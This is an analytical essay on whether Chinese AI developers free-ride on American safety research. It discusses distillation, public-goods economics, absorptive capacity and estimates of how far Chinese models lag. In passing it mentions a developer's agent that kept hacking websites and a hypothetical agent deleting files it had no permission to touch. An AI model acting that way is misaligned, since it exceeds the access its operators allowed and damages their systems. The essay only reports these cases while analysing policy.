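# Whether Chinese AI labs can free-ride on American safety and security research

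## Fast followers and the free-riding argument

Chinese AI developers trail the leading American ones by some months, and they learn a good deal from what those companies publish, sell and fail to keep secret. Few people dispute this about AI capabilities. The free-riding argument extends it to safety. According to this argument, American developers pay for research on making their systems behave as intended and protecting them from theft and misuse. Chinese developers then get the results at little cost, which gives the Americans less reason to keep paying. The argument bears on how much safety work the American government can demand of its companies while they compete with China, and on whether those companies should publish what they find.

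### Leaders and followers

Three American companies lead the field: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In China, Alibaba and ByteDance are technology giants with other businesses that can fund their AI work. Alibaba runs online retail and cloud computing businesses and makes the Qwen models. ByteDance is the company behind TikTok and runs the popular chatbot Doubao. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are startups.

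DeepSeek is the best known abroad. In January 2025 it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and that it claimed to have trained for about $6 million. Nvidia, the American chip designer, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek owes its line of business to ChatGPT, an American product. According to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, an account of visits to several Chinese developers in May 2026, DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had been trying out self-driving cars among other things, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT took off in late 2022.

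All of these companies have far fewer resources than the leaders. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Yet the Chinese companies' best models are only about six months behind.

### How one developer learns from another

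A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. In the next stage, the developer gives the model examples of good answers and rewards it for solving problems correctly. The model also learns at this stage to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a nerve agent. The developer then builds a service around the finished model, often with filters on inputs and outputs and staff who watch for abusive accounts. These measures against misuse, including the trained refusals, are called safeguards.

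Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer asks a stronger model millions of questions, records its answers (and its reasoning, where available), and trains its own model to imitate them. 80,000 Hours likens this to copying a top student's worked solutions. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones without objection, but distilling a competitor's model is contentious. The newsletter AI Under Heaven recounts that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory magazine, has defended distillation as a legitimate technical practice.

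Most of the Chinese developers also release the weights, or trained parameters, of their best models, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Researchers at these companies gave the Lingua Sinica visitors practical reasons for this, and one at Moonshot said that without it "no-one knows who we are." The leading American developers offer their best models only through a paid service. This difference matters greatly for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer who has released the weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse; supporters of open weights reply that they value this freedom from any one company's control, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports. Open weights also let American developers study the Chinese models, so both sides can learn from each other.

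Capability research aims to make models do more. Safety research aims to make them do what their developers and users intend, and to measure and reduce the harm they can do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, names three branches of safety research: methods for getting useful work from an untrusted system, tests for dangerous capabilities, and "mechanistic interpretability", the study of what the numbers inside a model do. The paper puts the oldest of these at about five years old. Security research protects models from theft and misuse, and finds and fixes software flaws that an AI system could exploit.

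These categories overlap in practice. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that a lot of safety work is ordinary engineering that any company would do to make its product usable. On the Lingua Sinica trip, for example, a developer training AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) said the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites, which is both a safety problem and a product defect. The Chinese word *anquan* also covers both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading too much Western meaning into the word, citing the AI safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

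### The fast-follow strategy

A fast follower lets others prove what works, then reproduces it soon after at lower cost. Scott Alexander attributes this strategy to China in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay. He argues that safety rules would not make America lose its lead, and estimates that they would add about 1% to training costs. Alexander divides the race into compute (chips in data centres), models (which companies use the compute to train), and applications (which use the models). America had about ten times China's compute, which he converts to a lead of one to two years. Because a model's quality depends mostly on the compute used to train it, America also leads in models.

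In his account, China concedes that catching up in chip-making will take about ten years. Until then, it accepts second place in models and uses smuggled chips and stolen American advances to keep the gap at one or two years, when it might otherwise be four or five. It plans to win on applications. On this view, China comes out ahead if its weaker model already runs factories, robots, drones and missile targeting while America's better one sits in a data centre answering questions.

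Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had given a more sardonic version in November 2024, in a comment on Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. That post was about a congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at nearly everything. Larks (2024) reposted almost the whole comment on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Gwern was relaying the views of Steve Hsu, a physicist and podcaster just back from China. In Gwern's retelling, Chinese science rewards safe, incremental work over daring leaps but does superb follow-up once somebody sets a clear target, and nobody at the top wants to spend a billion dollars on a single training run. The Americans can race ahead, and China "will stroll along, and scoop up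 the results", then produce them at scale and undercut the inventors, as the carmaker BYD did to Tesla.

Gwern addressed this argument to Americans who want to race. He asked what the winner would do with its lead if rivals could "borrow/steal/imitate" the first AGI within a year or two. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the edited version on his own site, keeps that question and drops the description of China, which was the weaker part.

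This evidence was weaker because so much of it is inference. Alexander says in a footnote that his section on the state of the race comes mostly from personal conversations, though he adds that two other analysts, Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball, reached similar conclusions. Gwern's account of China strolling is second-hand, and Hsu, his source, described something close to the opposite. In the comments on Larks's post, a reader called 1a3orn described Gwern as a "somewhat lossy reflection" of Hsu and quoted the podcast, in which Hsu talks of national plans to build data centres and keep up with AI, and of confidence that China will not fall far behind in the race for AGI. Hsu then clarified, in a reply that another commenter copied over, that government and industry do plan together to stay at the frontier.

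Other commentators on Chinese strategy are similarly divided. Strange Loop Canon calls the fast-follower claim "awfully load bearing" for Alexander's conclusion, and rather convenient. It objects that Liang of DeepSeek has said he believes in superintelligence, that China leads outright in electric cars and solar panels, and that the Party can redirect capital quickly when it changes its mind. One participant in the discussion of *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* pointed out that DeepSeek's celebrated models had not advanced the frontier of capability, which fits Gwern's picture, but thought they had made the Party more interested in AGI, which does not fit it. Chan (2026) is closer to Alexander. He reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies do work on self-improving AI but think the decisive moment is far off, and that policymakers care more about supply chains and adoption.

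The companies' behavior is firmer evidence. AI Under Heaven observes that Chinese equivalents arrive roughly four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic launches something. A former ByteDance researcher said that some developers who could have built their own infrastructure distilled Claude instead "just to be fast," because chips and good data were short and competition was fierce. A company in that position lets someone else take the risk of trying a thing first, and it needs no instruction from Beijing to do so. The people in charge don't seem content with following. Liang said in July 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation it would "forever be a follower". Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one Chinese outlet, his reason was that copying Claude could at best keep closing the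 gap and would make it hard to overtake anyone, although The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Following looks more like a position that Chinese developers are in, and would like to get out of, than a plan that anyone in China adopted. The free-riding argument requires only that they are in that position, whether or not anyone planned it.

### The argument in four premises

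Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. What American developers learn reaches Chinese developers within months, for much less than it cost.
2. This holds for safety and security work as well as for capabilities.
3. Chinese developers use that work and so do less of their own.
4. The leaders therefore gain less from safety spending, and spend less.

Nobody appears to have put all four together in print. People who accuse China of free-riding on American AI are mostly talking about capabilities. The argument above is a reconstruction from the views of different writers, some of whom would reject it as a whole.

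The most widely held part of the argument is that capabilities spread quickly and cheaply from American labs to Chinese ones. Alexander treats it as normal that one country's advances are soon "diffused to (or stolen by)" the other, and Gwern's question to the racers depends on it. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. Some who make this claim have money at stake. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, grants that the American companies' safety views are often sincere but notes that cheap Chinese models threaten their business. That financial interest is a reason to check their figures but doesn't make the figures wrong.

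Visitors to China report that American safety work reaches Chinese developers too. The developer whose agent kept hacking websites had built its own safety framework but also drew on METR, an American non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, reports in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that researchers at a safety event in Beijing credited METR and other Western groups with prior work. He also reports that a large Chinese technology company has an agent read the American safety debate every day and write a report on it. It is less clear whether Chinese models end up with the same protections, since a developer can copy a model's skills without keeping its restraint. Just Security, a law and policy publication, says that the original developer's safeguards do not necessarily transfer to a distilled model.

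Of the steps in the free-riding argument, the claim that Chinese labs do less safety work of their own because they can use American work has the fewest defenders. DT Next's *Risk and reward*, an opinion column of July 2026, comes closest. Its writer had long suspected China of using open models to undercut Silicon Valley while "letting Washington worry about the risks", but the column does not discuss who does the research. The writer also partly retracts the suspicion, having taken the fact that Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3 was headed for open release like its predecessors as a sign that Beijing simply does not rate the dangers very high. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asserts that Chinese companies do less than American ones to test for dangerous capabilities and to follow published safety policies, but does not attribute this to their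 use of American safety work.

Several other causes could produce the same shortfall:

- Money. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* finds that independent safety work in China has almost none, and traces this to charity law and state control of non-profits.
- Compute and conviction. Staff at Moonshot told the Lingua Sinica group that safety research was "overrated", and that with so little compute they had small need to study the dangers of superintelligence.
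- Distance from the danger. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that Americans debate, according to Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*
- Indifference. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, which is about reckless developers in general, argues that financial incentives may lead them to reject even convincing safety research. A company that ignores American findings is not free-riding on them.

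The shortfall counts as free-riding only if it would shrink if the American work were unavailable, and none of these writers shows that it would. Labenz's figures further complicate the premise. Chinese papers on AI safety rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026, during the years when there was the most American work to borrow.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* comes closest to describing the leaders' incentives, though it does not discuss China. It argues that safety research costs a lot up front and benefits many who did not pay for it, so companies probably do too little of it. This is the economic core of the free-riding argument, and it applies wherever the beneficiaries are. In China's case, the effect on a leading company's incentives also depends on why it did the research. A quick copy by a Chinese rival destroys much of the research's value if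 the company hoped to sell a safer product than its rivals, but helps the company if it wanted fewer disasters.

Other writers predict the same underspending for a different reason, and the two arguments are easy to confuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each company devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more companies join the race. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as saying that the American lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. In all of these accounts, safety suffers because it takes time or money away from speed, and it would suffer just as much if rivals never read the leader's research. Public grants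 for safety work could make up for benefits that leak to competitors, but they would do little for a company that is afraid of losing three months.

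## What counts as free-riding, and which safety work allows it

Free-riding has a narrower meaning in economics than in arguments about China. A company that learns from a rival, profits from its research or even steals from it is free-riding only if it spends less on its own research as a result. The term comes from the theory of public goods, so it also matters whether safety work is a public good.

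### Public goods

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily keep others from using. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. They usually credit the theory to Paul Samuelson, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, although the idea is older.

The economist Scott Barrett uses national defence as his example of a public good in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*. An army that protects one citizen also protects the neighbours, including any who paid nothing towards it. People who benefit either way have little reason to pay, and if nobody pays there is no army. A government can fund an army by taxing everyone, but no world government exists to tax countries for a stable climate.

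Some goods have only one of the two properties. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives academic journals and satellite networks as examples of "club goods", which many people can use at once but whose owners can charge for access. Ocean fish are the reverse, since anyone may catch them but they can run out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* also distinguishes failing to contribute resources from failing to hold back, as when one factory keeps polluting while others cut down. Paying for safety research contributes resources, and delaying a dangerous model is a form of holding back. A developer that rushes ahead while others wait takes advantage of them even if it reads none of their research.

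### The test for free-riding

Free-riding means using a good that others pay for while contributing less than one would if it weren't available free. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, has a small model that makes the comparison exact. Two parties choose how much effort, x₁ and x₂, to put into keeping a shared system working. Party 1 gains v₁ if it works and pays c₁ for each unit of effort. P is the probability that it works, which rises with total effort, though by less and less. Party 1's expected payoff is:

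v₁ × P(x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

Working alone, party 1 would add effort until another unit would cost more than it brought in, for a total of x̄₁. If party 2 has already supplied x₂, party 1 supplies only x̄₁ − x₂ (or nothing, if that is negative), so each unit from party 2 displaces one of party 1's. In equilibrium, the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other does none. But a developer that would have spent nothing on safety anyway has an x̄ of zero, so although it may be reckless, the other party's work has not displaced any of its own.

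This test separates free-riding from things that people confuse with it, such as learning from published work and receiving spillovers. A company that reads a rival's paper may build on it, publish the next one and end up spending more on safety than it had planned. A spillover is a benefit that reaches someone who didn't pay for it. Every free-rider receives one, but some people who receive spillovers aren't free-riding. For example, a villager who has never heard of AI is a little safer when an American company refuses to help a terrorist.

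Breach of contract and theft both involve taking something without permission. A company breaches a contract if it accepts terms of service that forbid training a competing model on a model's answers, then trains one anyway. It commits theft if it copies protected weights from a rival's server. A company that does either might also be free-riding, if it cuts its own research because taking is cheaper. The remedies differ because an owner who can keep others out needs better security and legal enforcement, while the provider of a public good needs a subsidy or partners who will share the cost.

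### Best shots and weakest links

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good need not simply add up. Varian illustrates the possibilities with a city's defences, and Barrett with threats to the whole world:

- Aggregate effort, X = x₁ + x₂ + …: the wall's strength depends on all the builders' work together. Climate change is like this, since total emissions are what matter.
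- Weakest link, X = min(x₁, x₂, …): the wall is only as good as its lowest point. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to his original paper, gives this formula. Eradicating smallpox took every country's cooperation, and the last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977.
- Best shot, X = max(x₁, x₂, …): there are several walls and only the highest counts. One country that deflects an asteroid saves everybody.

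Free-riding is most tempting with a best-shot good, because a second-best effort adds nothing. If a safety method is worth 10 to each of two developers and costs 8 to find, either would gain by paying for it, though each would rather the other did. If it costs 15, neither pays, although the method would be worth 20 to them together. Barrett is confident that somebody would deflect the asteroid, since the stakes for any one large country far exceed the cost. Anomaly, in a *Book Review* (2009) of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, is more doubtful about best-shot goods in general and expects leaders to try to make other countries pay if those countries can afford it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the most free-riding with best-shot goods and the least with weakest-link ones. Their subjects behaved accordingly,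 which fits the more pessimistic view of the incentives.

It would be wasteful for every developer to rediscover the same method. Hirshleifer's analysis, as Varian summarises it, implies that for a best-shot good it is usually efficient for only the lowest-cost provider to contribute. But that provider does too little because it weighs only its own gain. A follower that leaves discovery to the leader may therefore be doing what a sensible planner would want, except that it doesn't help pay for the work.

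The leader can also free-ride. Varian finds that when the second party can see what the first has done, the first may do nothing and leave the work to the second, provided that both care about the result to a similar degree. American developers move first, but a company whose model is already dangerous can hardly wait six months for a Chinese company to find a fix.

With weakest-link goods, the lowest effort sets the common level, so neither party can free-ride, and any effort beyond the other party's is wasted. Party 1 therefore does best by matching party 2's effort, up to x̄₁, the level it would have chosen alone. Many outcomes are stable, from no effort up to the most that the less willing party would choose. In Varian's model, such systems also become less reliable as more parties with differing costs join, because the weakest member of a larger group is likely to be worse.

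Safety work includes goods of each kind. A discovered method is a best-shot good, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest two examples, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) and techniques for keeping a model reliable under unusual or hostile inputs. They class shared standards for safety testing as an aggregate-effort good, which needs contributions from many parties. They class basic safety measures and monitoring as a weakest-link good, needed wherever anyone builds or uses AI, because unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, as a disease outbreak can.

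Running every powerful system safely is only roughly a weakest-link good. A weak model can't do much damage even if its developer is careless, and well-run systems may help defend against badly run ones. The comparison with smallpox becomes more accurate as the follower's models become more capable.

This creates a problem for the third premise of the free-riding argument, that Chinese developers use American safety work and so do less of their own. A Chinese developer can borrow an American method instead of discovering its own, but it must still train its model with the method, test the result and watch for abuse. If it skips these steps, it is neglecting safety but not free-riding, because the work American companies do on their own models can't replace those steps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of competing labs, likewise treats publishing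 safety findings and enforcing how much of its resources each lab devotes to safety as separate policies with different effects.

### Absorptive capacity

Borrowing a method also takes some research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies do research partly so they can learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. They showed that spillovers can therefore encourage research, whereas the older view was that spillovers discourage it because rivals get the benefit.

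Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) named this ability and defined it as recognising the value of outside information, taking it in and applying it commercially. It depends mostly on what a company already knows. The paper cites a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students starting from nothing. Companies often rely on a "gatekeeper", someone who follows outside work and translates it for colleagues. The Chinese technology company that has an AI agent read the American safety debate every day has more or less automated this job. Cohen and Levinthal warn that a gatekeeper may not be enough, because the people who receive the reports need some background too. They also argue that a company that doesn't invest in a field early may find it hard to enter later.

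Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, put the same idea into an equation for countries. Let A be a country's productivity and F the productivity of the world leader. Then:

next year's A − this year's A = n(γ − 1)A + m(F − A)

The first term is growth from the country's own inventions, where n is how intensively it innovates and γ is the factor by which an invention multiplies productivity. The second is growth from imitation, which depends on the distance to the leader and on m, how intensively the country imitates. A large gap leaves more to copy, but raising m takes research effort, just as raising n does. Aghion and Jaravel apply this to clean technology that rich countries invent and poor ones adopt, which they call "not an entirely free lunch". They say it is an open empirical question whether more invention in the rich countries would persuade the poor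 ones to make the necessary investment.

A Chinese lab that stopped doing its own safety research would soon have nobody who could tell a good American paper from a bad one, which limits how far it can free-ride. The limit may be loose, though, because much safety work uses the same skills as training any large model, and Chinese developers have plenty of people with those skills. Research that a lab does so that it can borrow from others also doesn't necessarily count as a contribution. If the lab keeps its results to itself, nobody else benefits from the work it did.

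### Four cases

Of the four examples that follow, only the published one offers an outsider much of a free ride.

Suppose a published paper explains how to train a model to refuse to help make nerve agents without also refusing to help with chemistry homework. Its authors can't stop readers from using the method, and reading the paper costs almost nothing. A lab that would have assigned ten researchers to the problem can have them work on something else, so it free-rides on the discovery. It still has to adapt the method to its own model, pay for the training runs and check that it worked.

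A refusal filter on a company's own servers is close to a private good. It is typically a smaller model that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company decides whose traffic to check, and computing power spent on one request isn't available for the next. Customers pay for the filtering through the price of the service. A Chinese developer can't run the filter on its own model's traffic unless the American company sells or loses it, so the developer can take at most the idea for free. However, if the filter stops someone from building a weapon, people everywhere are safer, and nobody can be excluded from that benefit. The benefit lasts only while the would-be attacker has no equally capable, unfiltered model to use.

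A list of test questions about dangerous capabilities is a club good if the developers who share it keep it within their group. Suppose several developers pool questions that test whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen. The list is easy to copy, though grading the answers takes experts. But the developers have good reason to keep it private, because if the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model may answer from memory, and the test no longer measures what it could work out when given a new question. Publication might also show an attacker which details matter. A member that runs the tests but contributes no questions is free-riding if it would otherwise have written some, and the others can expel it. A developer outside the group gets no benefit from the list unless it leaks.

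The last case is an unwritten procedure for investigating a misbehaving model. When an AI agent deletes files it had no permission to touch, a few engineers may know from experience which logs to read first, what training data to suspect and how to reproduce the fault. The company needn't guard this knowledge, because there is nothing for rivals to read. A rival can hire the engineers, but then it pays their salaries and the first company has fewer of them. It can also build up the same experience by investigating its own models' failures, but this would take a while, since psychological research cited by Cohen and Levinthal found that people learn to solve problems through many practice trials. Neither route is free-riding. Visits and conference talks may pass on a few tips. Somebody could also write the procedure down, which would make it much like the published training method, although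 a good deal of the judgement would probably stay with the engineers.

### AI safety as a global public good

The Oxford paper says AI safety has the familiar free-rider problem, among countries and research institutions as well as companies, and it doesn't single out China. Its sixteen contributors come mostly from Western and Chinese institutions, and they don't necessarily agree with every point. The paper notes that a Chinese report presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 called AI safety a global public good, as did a group of Chinese and Western scientists in Venice two months later. The scientists gave this as a reason for countries to work together, and proposed funds for independent safety research.

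Blomquist and colleagues distinguish between the good itself, a world in which AI systems are safe, and the tools for getting there. Nobody can keep a country from enjoying a safer world, but a company may patent a technique or keep it secret. They expect such barriers to be temporary, because researchers in this field have usually published early and openly. This is reasonable for knowledge. They also say that safety measures, once in use, naturally protect people beyond the place that made them. The case of the refusal filter shows that this claim is weaker.

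The paper also raises the possibility that a large state gains so much from a public good that it will pay for it whatever anyone else does, which would weaken the free-riding argument. The United States could then fund safety research for its own protection, and China would benefit too. However, the paper warns that great powers acting separately might still race each other.

The term "free-riding" fits worst where safety work also makes models more capable. A better understanding of what goes on inside a model may help its developer supervise it, but may also help someone build a more powerful one. Blomquist and colleagues list work that they think a developer could share without giving away capabilities: tools for detecting harmful content, testing protocols, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. They list other work as bound up with capability, including reliability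 improvements and methods for supervising systems too complex for people to check unaided. Evaluation frameworks appear on both lists, and the paper uses interpretability tools first as an example of entanglement and later as an example of work that people could credibly separate. These classifications rest on the contributors' judgement rather than on tests. Where they are right about entanglement, a company has one commercial reason to do the work and another to keep it secret, and both make the work look less like a public good.

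Safety research also requires researchers and chips, which, unlike findings, can't be used in two places at once. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this problem with its own proposal for an international AI safety project. The project might speed up safety research or spread its results more widely, but it might also take researchers away from the frontier companies, where they could be more useful.

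Calling safety everybody's responsibility could also let the few companies and governments that build the most powerful systems escape accountability, according to Blomquist and colleagues. Poorer countries, remembering the climate negotiations, may suspect that rules made in the name of a common good will hold back their own development. And a company that expects to pay for research alone but have to share the findings may do less of it.

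## How quickly American methods and capabilities reach Chinese labs

The first premise is that what American developers learn reaches Chinese developers within months, for much less than the Americans spent. The delay is fairly easy to measure, because anyone can give a new Chinese model and an older American one the same tests. Measuring how much of the Chinese model's capability came from American developers is much harder. A developer could trail by six months because it copies everything six months late or because it does its own research on fewer chips, and the test scores would look the same.

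### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that time has been American.

Other estimates are similar, though they compare different things. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found two leading Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, level with frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. The Economist, in an October 2026 article carried by the Hindustan Times, puts Chinese AI three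 to six months behind. Mozilla gave the same range in September for open-weight models in general, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to China's position, since some American developers release their weights too.

The gap also depends on the task. Moonshot claims that its Kimi K3 is comparable to the best American models. Within hours of its launch, K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, cites a joint assessment by the American and British governments that K3 was closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities.

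These estimates change partly because of when models are released. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability). Published figures are nearly always backward-looking, because a forward-looking gap is a forecast. Suppose an American model reaches some score in January and a Chinese model reaches it in July. The backward-looking gap is six months at the Chinese launch, and it grows to ten months by November if no better Chinese model comes out before then, even if Chinese engineers have been making steady progress.

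Epoch also dates models by their public release, which probably understates the American lead. ChinaTalk, in an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if America slowed down, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a Chinese company finishes and releases an equivalent in October, the public record shows a gap of six months when the real gap is nine. The ChinaTalk article adds about two months to Epoch's seven for this reason, though that is a personal estimate. The release date is still the right starting point for measuring how fast a capability can spread once rivals have access to it, because nobody outside the company can train on a model's answers until it's on sale.

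The gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that it could reach nine months, because the US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to distil. Zhipu had reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. However, the nine-month figure is a projection, and the same article cited a comparison of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in which Epoch still found a gap of six to seven months.

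### What the lag would be without distillation

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation closes about half the gap that America's compute advantage would otherwise produce. This is the best-known attempt to separate borrowing from homegrown progress. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from America's 16-to-one advantage in compute, a ratio that already counts what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put America about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves 6.5, close to the gap that Epoch observes.

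These figures fit a simple formula. If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, k, then:

lead in months = k × log₂(compute ratio)

Sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead makes k 3.25 months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months is worth two doublings, or four times the compute. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

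The result depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and published estimates vary. IFP itself puts the ratio at about ten to one in an August 2026 report on automated AI research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nine to one, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discusses a case of five to one. The table keeps k at 3.25 and subtracts the observed lag from the lead that compute alone would give. The remainder is the most that distillation could explain if nothing else helped or hindered the Chinese labs.

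| Compute ratio | Source of the ratio | Lead from compute alone | Remainder if the lag is 6.5 months | Remainder if the lag is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | ChinaTalk, reporting IFP | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 4.0 months |
| 10 | IFP | 10.8 months | 4.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 9 | Parrack | 10.3 months | 3.8 months | 1.3 months |
| 5 | AI Futures Project | 7.5 months | 1.0 month | none |

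The value of k matters as much. With 16 times the compute and a lag of 6.5 months, distillation would account for 3.5 months if k is 2.5 and 9.5 months if k is 4. According to IFP's August report, America leads by about eight months, and countering distillation could add about seven more. If ten times the compute produces that combined lead of 15 months, k is about 4.5, well above the 3.25 in the other calculation.

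Several estimates of distillation's effect agree, but they may not be independent. The August report puts the effect at seven months, and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told The Economist that the gap could almost double without distillation. IFP attributes its seven-month figure to "a US industry estimate", and the industry has a stake in the answer. Khan's centre is affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*.

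The evidence on how much a model gains from distillation is also thin. IFP calibrated its figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its reasoning model, R1. The Economist describes a result of this kind, in which a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. That is a large gain, but the small model had a lot to learn, answers in mathematics are easy to check, and DeepSeek could see the larger model's full reasoning. A Chinese developer trying to match Claude would be training a bigger model, and much of Claude's reasoning is hidden. On the other hand, IFP notes that the smaller a Chinese model is relative to the American model it learns from, the less it can benefit.

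The calculation also assumes that Chinese and American labs get the same results from the same compute. If Chinese labs are more efficient, some of what the calculation attributes to distillation is their own work. ChinaTalk doubts that they are, citing Epoch's Anson Ho, who argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments, so there is no reason they would innovate more slowly. The best American lab's compute advantage over the best Chinese lab could also be larger or smaller than the national ratio because, as the AI Futures Project points out, chips in both countries are split among many companies and uses other than AI.

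Subtracting 6.5 months from the 13 that the compute gap predicts also leaves no room for other kinds of borrowing. Chinese labs read American papers and hire people who have worked in America, and ChinaTalk itself suspects that all this together is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. If the true lag is nine months and distillation alone recovers 6.5, then China would trail by at least 15.5 months without it, which is more than the compute gap predicts. Either something besides compute is holding Chinese labs back, or one of the numbers is wrong. The estimates support the claim that distillation saves China some months, but they aren't precise enough to favor 6.5 months over three or nine.

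### Papers, purchased data, people and theft

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for all the advantages a follower gets from having someone ahead. A cyclist who rides close behind another faces less wind and needs less effort to keep the same speed.

Published and partly published ideas are the oldest of these advantages. According to Epoch AI, they spread as researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct a competitor's method from the little it has made public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Even if a company keeps its method secret, it can hardly sell a product without revealing that the product works. Several labs followed OpenAI with reasoning models after it released the first one, o1. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed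 once somebody had shown that it could be done.

Knowing which methods work saves a lab money because most research spending goes on finding them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. A follower that already knew which methods worked could skip many of the failed experiments. It couldn't avoid the other 90% of the spending entirely, because some of that went on producing training data the follower would also need. Epoch also warns that the estimate covers one company in one year, but it is still the most direct support for the claim that followers spend much less.

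Followers can also buy the same training materials later for less. Developers now train models in "reinforcement learning environments", practice settings such as broken software with a program that checks whether the model has fixed it. According to ChinaTalk, the leading labs pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, and suppliers often sell them more widely some months later at far lower prices. A Chinese lab that buys at the lower price has paid for what it uses, but if suppliers rely on the first buyers to cover most of the cost of creating these materials, it also benefits in part from their spending.

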